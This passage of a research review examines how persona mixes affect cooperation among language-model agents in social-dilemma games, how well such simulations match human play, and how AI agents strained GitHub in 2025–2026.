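| Random types | 44% | 57% | 49% |
| ESFJ | 68% | 70% | 55% |
| ENTJ | 28% | 37% | 28% |

Qiu concludes that the hubs' personalities strictly determine the outcome and that cooperative hubs can double cooperation. The doubling is relative to uncooperative hubs. Compared with hubs of random types, ESFJ hubs raised cooperation by 6 to 24 percentage points. The test changes the group's composition as well as the placement of personas. If about half the hubs would otherwise have been feeling types, making all five ESFJ adds two or three feeling agents to the population. Hubs play many more games than other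 agents, so this change affects a much larger share of the games than of the agents. An experiment could isolate placement by keeping the same 50 personas and moving the feeling types from the edge of the network to the centre.

Information about the neighbourhood seems to have mattered more than the shape of the network. When Qiu removed the line about how many neighbours had cooperated, mutual cooperation fell to about 24% in every network. Two players who each cooperate independently 49% of the time, the rate in the pairs, would also both cooperate about 24% of the time (0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24). In the pairs, removing the record of the partner's past moves hardly changed cooperation. The agents in the networks apparently followed what most of their neighbours were doing, so a few well-connected personas could influence many others.

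The experiment shows that it matters which type occupies the centre of a network. It did not test whether a varied population does better than a uniform one, because none of these networks consisted entirely of feeling types or entirely of thinking types.

### Variety when everyone wants the same thing

In most other experiments on varied agents, the agents have no conflict of interest. They share a goal or exchange views, and none gains by leaving the others to contribute. These experiments can show whether different personas lead agents to take on different roles, but they give only indirect evidence about cooperation, where an agent may know which role the group needs and still refuse to fill it.

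The guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) comes closest to the collective-risk dilemma in requiring different members to do different things. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and after each attempt they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 53 and all ten agents follow the same strategy. If everyone says 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If everyone then says 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so these agents cannot succeed until some of them behave differently.

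Riedl compared groups with no personas, groups in which each agent had a detailed persona, and groups with personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas alone made agents consistently different from one another, but those differences complemented each other in ways that served the goal only when agents were also told to consider the others. Giving agents different personas therefore does not ensure that they will divide up the work, even when they share a goal.

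Variety also has a drawback in group reasoning. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents discuss logic puzzles, mixing different models instead of personas. Groups with more kinds of model improved more on their members' average first answer, but were more likely to end up below their best member's first answer. Both effects came from the agents' more varied first answers, and the number of different models had no further effect once the researchers accounted for that variety.

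In the same groups, varied starting answers helped when no agent began with the right one. Discussion then raised the average score by 0.18 if all three agents had started with different answers, compared with 0.10 if all three had started with the same answer. But disagreement can also lead a group to abandon a correct answer. When exactly one agent began with the right answer, the group finished below that agent's starting score in about half the runs.

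*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) separates variety in personality from average personality more carefully than the other studies. The experiment consists of 991 simulations of a social network in which 100 agents discuss political topics and answer factual questions. Each agent has a score from 0 to 1 on each of the Big Five personality traits. The simulation can change the spread of the scores while keeping their averages the same, so one society might consist of moderately agreeable agents and another of very agreeable and very disagreeable ones. An average near 0 or 1 leaves less room for spread, so Bin Tareaf also calculated each society's actual spread.

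Societies with varied personas held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into separate camps. Agents in uniform societies agreed more and heard fewer opposing views. Societies whose agents interacted more with others they disagreed with gave more accurate collective answers. However, this link appeared only between societies with different compositions, not among runs with the same composition, so something else about those compositions might explain it.

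The traits also interacted, so raising openness increased polarisation in disagreeable societies but reduced it in agreeable ones. A fair test may therefore need to control which traits occur together, as well as the average of each trait.

Moderate variety may be better than either extreme. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues gave agents different mixtures of Schwartz's basic values, then let them interact freely and write a constitution for their community. Communities with more diverse values had more stable values and wrote more creative principles, but the benefits diminished as diversity grew, and extreme differences led to instability. Agents give up nothing by agreeing on a constitution, so the result leaves open whether a diverse community would obey its rules when its members could gain by breaking them.

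### Many personas, few behaviours

All these comparisons assume that agents with different personas behave differently. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, occupation, politics and hobbies. Eight models, most of them small or medium-sized, answered a 44-item personality questionnaire and 131 moral questions and wrote self-introductions, all in character. None of the eight produced a population as varied as real people, a problem the researchers call persona collapse.

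One of their measures counts how many answers a population effectively uses. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of agents that choose each answer, the effective number is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Effective variety equals 5 when agents spread evenly over five answers and 1 when they all give the same one. On the moral questions, which offered five answers, Qwen3-4B averaged 1.2, and all of its personas gave the same answer on 17 questions. The same formula can be applied to behaviour in a game. A group of ten differently named personas has an effective variety of only about 1.5 if eight play alike and the other two each play in their own way.

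When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the population covered little more of the range of human answers. Further training on role-play narrowed the range of answers on the personality questionnaire in both pairs of models where the researchers could isolate its effect. But the range also depended on the task, and the model with the narrowest range of personality answers had the widest range on the moral questions. None of these tests involved a social dilemma, and an agent's answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to how varied a group will be in one.

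The models that followed their personas most closely had the opposite fault, separating agents with high and low levels of a trait far more sharply than people differ. Psychologists often measure such a gap by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within each group. The result is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 for personality differences between groups of people. For Qwen3-32B it was 13.7, which leaves almost no overlap between the two groups. If selfish and prosocial personas worked like this in a game, a mixed group would contain only the two extremes.

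By contrast, in some games the selfish and prosocial strategies that Willis and colleagues collected varied at least as much within each type as between the two. Agents that share a persona can therefore behave differently, while a group with many personas can behave almost uniformly. To test whether variety in behaviour helps, an experiment would have to record how each agent responds to the same set of histories, then form groups that differ in how varied those responses are but have the same average rate of cooperation.

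## How far the simulations stand in for people or deployed agents

Some researchers use simulated groups to learn about people, which requires evidence that agents with personas behave as people do. Others want to know what will happen when AI agents act for many users at once, which requires evidence that the agents behave in simulations as they would when deployed. Agents can fail to behave like people and still behave as they would when deployed, so evidence against the first use does not necessarily count against the second.

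### The right average from the wrong rules

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. The players were placed on two networks, a grid of 625 positions with about four neighbours each and an irregular network of 604 positions with between two and 16 neighbours each. In every round, each player chose either to cooperate or to defect, and that choice applied to all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 and left the cooperator with nothing, and two defectors earned nothing. The prompts called the moves GREEN and BROWN so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

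The nine open-weight models tested cooperated at very different rates. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the grid, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. Its agents' cooperation fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's had. Because the researchers chose the model for its match on the grid, that match is weak evidence that its agents behave like people, and the finer comparisons are a better test.

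The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets. In the last two rows, the experiment reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

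In three of the four conditions, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. The researchers also calculated a baseline in which everyone ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random at the human average rate. With fixed neighbours, this baseline matched the variation among people about as well as the best simulation on the grid, and better than any simulation on the irregular network.

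The agents also followed different rules from people. The study measured how likely a player was to cooperate, given how many neighbours had just cooperated and what the player itself had just done. On the fixed grid, the cooperation rate of agents that had just cooperated differed from the human rate by about 40 percentage points. Agents that had just defected were closer to the human rate, but they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

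Some people in the original experiment may have played without a stable strategy, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose at random. On the fixed grid, this cut the error after cooperation from 40 points to about 26, and the rises and falls in cooperation matched the human data more closely. The response after defection still went in the wrong direction. When neighbours changed, the error after defection on the grid rose from 5 points to 9. Random players cooperate half the time whatever their neighbours do, so if the curves include them, some of the improvement comes from averaging two kinds of player rather than from agents behaving more like people.

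The study also tested personas, which made little difference. These personas only described the agent as a student, gave it a gender, or did both, so the study doesn't show what effect selfish and prosocial personas would have had.

### Contributions that don't decline

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published results from human experiments. In the public goods game, four players each received 20 points in each of ten rounds, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player. People typically contribute about half their points at first and around 15% by the end.

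Of the eleven models that completed enough runs of this game, eight started within 10 percentage points of the human average, but none finished within that range. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, and three gave the same amount. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined, from 15% to nothing, so it began about where people finish. A simple formula, a rule-based conditional cooperator, reproduced the human decline far better than any of the language models, with contributions falling from 48% to 7% in the same game.

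Even in the first round, the simulations can match people's average contribution without matching the individual behavior that produces it. Groups running on Qwen3-14B gave an average of exactly half in every run, in both the first and last rounds. Half is close to the human average, but the human average comes from a mixture of free-riders, conditional cooperators and others.

The models also responded differently from people to punishment. In human experiments, letting players fine each other usually raises contributions. In the simulations, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on fines. Such a simulation could therefore lead a researcher to reject a rule that would help a human group.

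Irrelevant details of the prompt sometimes had large effects. When the prompt listed the two moves in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 points. Presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's public goods contributions by 21 points. Most format changes had no significant effect, though, and content changes mattered much more often. For example, a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two models that otherwise always cooperated.

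Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulations can support exploratory claims about people, for example a hypothesis about how an interaction begins. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and only one had been trained specifically for reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models. The human results also come mainly from university students in Western countries.

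### Why response rules matter for composition

Two groups can behave identically until somebody selfish joins. Take the two groups of ten prosocial agents from the earlier public goods examples, one in which every agent needs five other contributors and one in which the thresholds run from zero to nine. The average threshold is almost the same in both. Both groups contribute fully in every round. The table shows how many contributors remain, on average, when agents that always defect replace randomly chosen members:

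| Defectors in the group | Everyone needs five others | Needs range from zero to nine others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 |

Cooperation in the uniform group holds up with four defectors and collapses with the fifth, while the varied group loses most of its cooperation with the first one or two. Checking only the all-prosocial groups against human data would not show which pattern to expect.

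The simulated populations in the network study varied too little, which in this example would make a group look more stable than it is and its eventual collapse look too sudden. The study measured how much cooperation rates varied, not thresholds, so the real error could be different. But a tipping point depends on how individuals respond to one another, and the agents differ most from people in those responses. The share of selfish agents at which a simulated group collapses therefore can't be used to estimate the tipping point of a human group.

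### Profiles built from human play

Better descriptions of people might produce better imitations. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built descriptions from records of real games. Their public goods data came from an experiment that varied 14 features of the game, including group size and whether players could talk, reward or punish. A language model read the records of 366 games, each with a different design, and wrote a profile of each of the 3,691 participants. In each profile, it scored up to 30 tendencies from 0 to 10, including only those with direct evidence in the record, and listed the evidence next to each score.

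To decide which tendencies to include, the researchers used another model to simulate 48 of the games with profiles drawn from the other 318. The most useful tendency was "withdrawal after adverse peer behavior", which measures how sharply someone cuts their contributions after others free-ride or a conflict breaks out. The researchers then simulated 250 further games with new participants and 40 designs not used in the first 366.

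The score compares group earnings in simulated and human games. A score of 0 means the simulation matches the human results no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it matches them about as closely as another human sample would.

| Description given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour only | 65.5 |
| Every tendency the record supported | 62.5 |
| Best of three general-purpose persona collections | 18.6 |
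| None | −1.0 |

The top score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 37.6 to 68.1, but it is clearly better than the score with no profile. The full profiles were no better than the single tendency. The human data appeared online after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have simply memorised the results.

The tendency that improved the predictions most, how a person reacts to free-riders, is the part of conditional cooperation that makes contributions fall. Most of the models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark lacked it. Telling a model about this reaction may therefore work better than giving it a general character. However, some other tendencies made the predictions worse, including a person's readiness to make promises and to reward others.

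The profiles do not yet solve the problem for composition, because the score covers group earnings, which could match even if individual agents respond differently from people. A similar problem arose in a game where two players each request a number of points and a bonus depends on how their requests compare. Profiles improved the match with the overall distribution of requests, but when Na and colleagues scored the predictions separately for each set of payoffs, the model did better without a profile. A profile from one type of game can also be harmful in another. The best profile from the request game scored −68 in public goods games.

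The researchers drew profiles from the whole pool of participants and did not vary how many strong withdrawers each group contained. They could test composition directly by fixing that number and comparing the simulated groups with human groups of the same make-up.

### From games to agents at work

A simulation meant to anticipate what AI agents will do should capture how they differ from people. Johnson (2026) takes this view in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. In that study, seven agents running on very small models decided each round whether to use a shared resource of limited capacity. Johnson argues that small models and small groups are realistic here, because devices such as cars and medical monitors may have to run a model locally without a reliable internet connection. Johnson also cites a test of the same game in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5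 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models, so a larger model does not guarantee better coordination.

Each of Johnson's agents used a language model only to predict the next number in a list of past demand, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability of using the resource. The results therefore apply to devices built this way, but are weak evidence about assistants that interpret a user's instructions.

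Willis and colleagues let the model choose the strategy in their games but allow only two moves, so that they could test a strategy against all 5,461 histories. With a third move, and agents that see how many opponents chose each one, there would be 1,111,111 histories. In practice, an assistant could also send fewer requests, try again later or switch to another service, and any of these might relieve the pressure before the group reached a tipping point.

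The assumption that agents are anonymous and cannot communicate is more realistic in some settings than in others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The anonymous games most resemble the third. In the first, the organisation can change every agent's instructions at once. In the second, the organisations could require agents to identify themselves or could cap each agent's usage.

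The composition sweep is limited more by its choice of models than by its number of runs, which is a smaller problem here than in the many experiments with ten runs or fewer. Companies may well choose small, cheap models like those in the sweep for routine work, but they cannot infer from the results how a stronger model would behave.

### What users ask for

Users are more likely to give an assistant a task than a persona. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave each agent the task of completing as many of one client's jobs as possible before their deadlines. In each time slot, the agent could send a job to one of two services or wait. The instruction to complete as many jobs as possible puts the client first, as a selfish persona would, without using the word "selfish" or anything like it.

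The groups left capacity unused even when they had shared evidence that it had increased. This underuse is the opposite of the overuse seen in the common-pool game, and an instruction to hold back for the sake of others could make it worse. The games of Willis and colleagues are poorly suited to detecting it because their prompts state the rules and payoffs, whereas deployed agents may have to infer how much a service can handle.

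One-word personas are useful for comparing how models interpret a general instruction, but they do not cover the range of instructions that real agents receive. Using four synonyms for each persona makes the results depend less on a single word, but it still leaves out deadlines, budgets, company policies and other factors that would weaken the persona's influence on the agent.

### The case for stress tests

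Willis and colleagues call their analysis of copying "structural rather than predictive", because they use it to find the mix of personas a population tends towards. They also argue that capability tests of individual models are not enough, because a model can score highly and still write strategies that undermine cooperation when many copies interact.

The researchers' tests require few resources, and a developer can read, test and reject a strategy before any user relies on it. A poor result also suggests to designers of shared systems where agents may need reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what they can do. In their 2025 study, the researchers also argue for inspecting strategies in advance.

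This is a good reason to run the tests, but an ideal stress test is harder than normal use, and these games are harder in some ways and easier in others. The agents cannot negotiate or identify a defector, but they know the payoffs and have only two moves. A model that does well could therefore still fail in deployment, and one that does badly needs further testing under conditions closer to its intended use.

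Inspecting the code also helps only if the deployed agent will run that code instead of calling the model at every step. Huynh and colleagues recommend testing agents across systematically varied environments instead of inferring their decision rules from one setting. Such tests would also show whether an agent responds to the incentives or behaves the same way regardless of them.

### Agents that share a real service

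Automated systems with different owners have already overloaded shared services. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites while collecting training data for language models. A much larger case in 2026 is GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, where many users' AI agents now work.

*GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025 and 275 million in a single week of 2026. It attributes the growth to AI agents and counts at least eight major incidents in the first three months of the year. In August, a new peak in traffic caused capacity failures that led to another outage, according to *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026).

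These outages also had technical causes. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes GitHub's account of an almost eight-hour outage in August. The traffic peak overwhelmed network equipment after a misconfigured rule had stopped one component from scaling up automatically. According to 宇航猿, an outage in February followed a change that made the system refresh stored user settings every two hours instead of every twelve. GitHub's chief technology officer blamed rapid growth, tight links between services and weak protection against clients that behave abnormally.

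GitHub's experience is good evidence that agents working for different people can strain a shared service, but it does little to show that they face the choice studied in the games. None of these accounts compares agents with different instructions or indicates that the agents could see the total load. If an agent cannot tell that it is slowing others down, even a strongly prosocial persona gives it no reason to hold back at the right moment.

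In response, GitHub planned a redesign for 30 times the load and started to charge for its coding assistant, Copilot, by use. LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) describes further plans to separate code storage from the computing that works on the code. These measures did not depend on the agents' personas either. More capacity makes the resource less scarce, and charging by use gives even a selfish user a reason to limit an agent's activity.

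### Findings that do not depend on human likeness

The best-supported result about AI agents is that cooperation differs between models. This difference appears in the composition sweep, the fishing villages and Bin Tareaf's benchmark, where cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. A company that switches models should test its instructions again, even if the wording stays the same.

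The effect of group size, clearest in Gemini's common-pool results, is also still a reason not to rely on tests with small groups. In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions are wasted when too many agents contribute. This follows from the payoffs, so it applies to any agents that face them. Many prosocial agents cooperated conditionally, which is a finding about the models tested and matters in practice only where agents can observe what others do.

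The exact tipping points do not carry over to people or deployed agents. A collapse at 40% prosocial agents is specific to a particular model, game and set of instructions, and changing any of these could shift the tipping point or eliminate it.

Unlike the other results, those on which personas spread depend on how people behave, even for a reader interested only in agents. The copying rule is an assumption about how users choose personas, so better evidence about language models cannot test it. Testing it would require records of how often users change their assistants' instructions and why.
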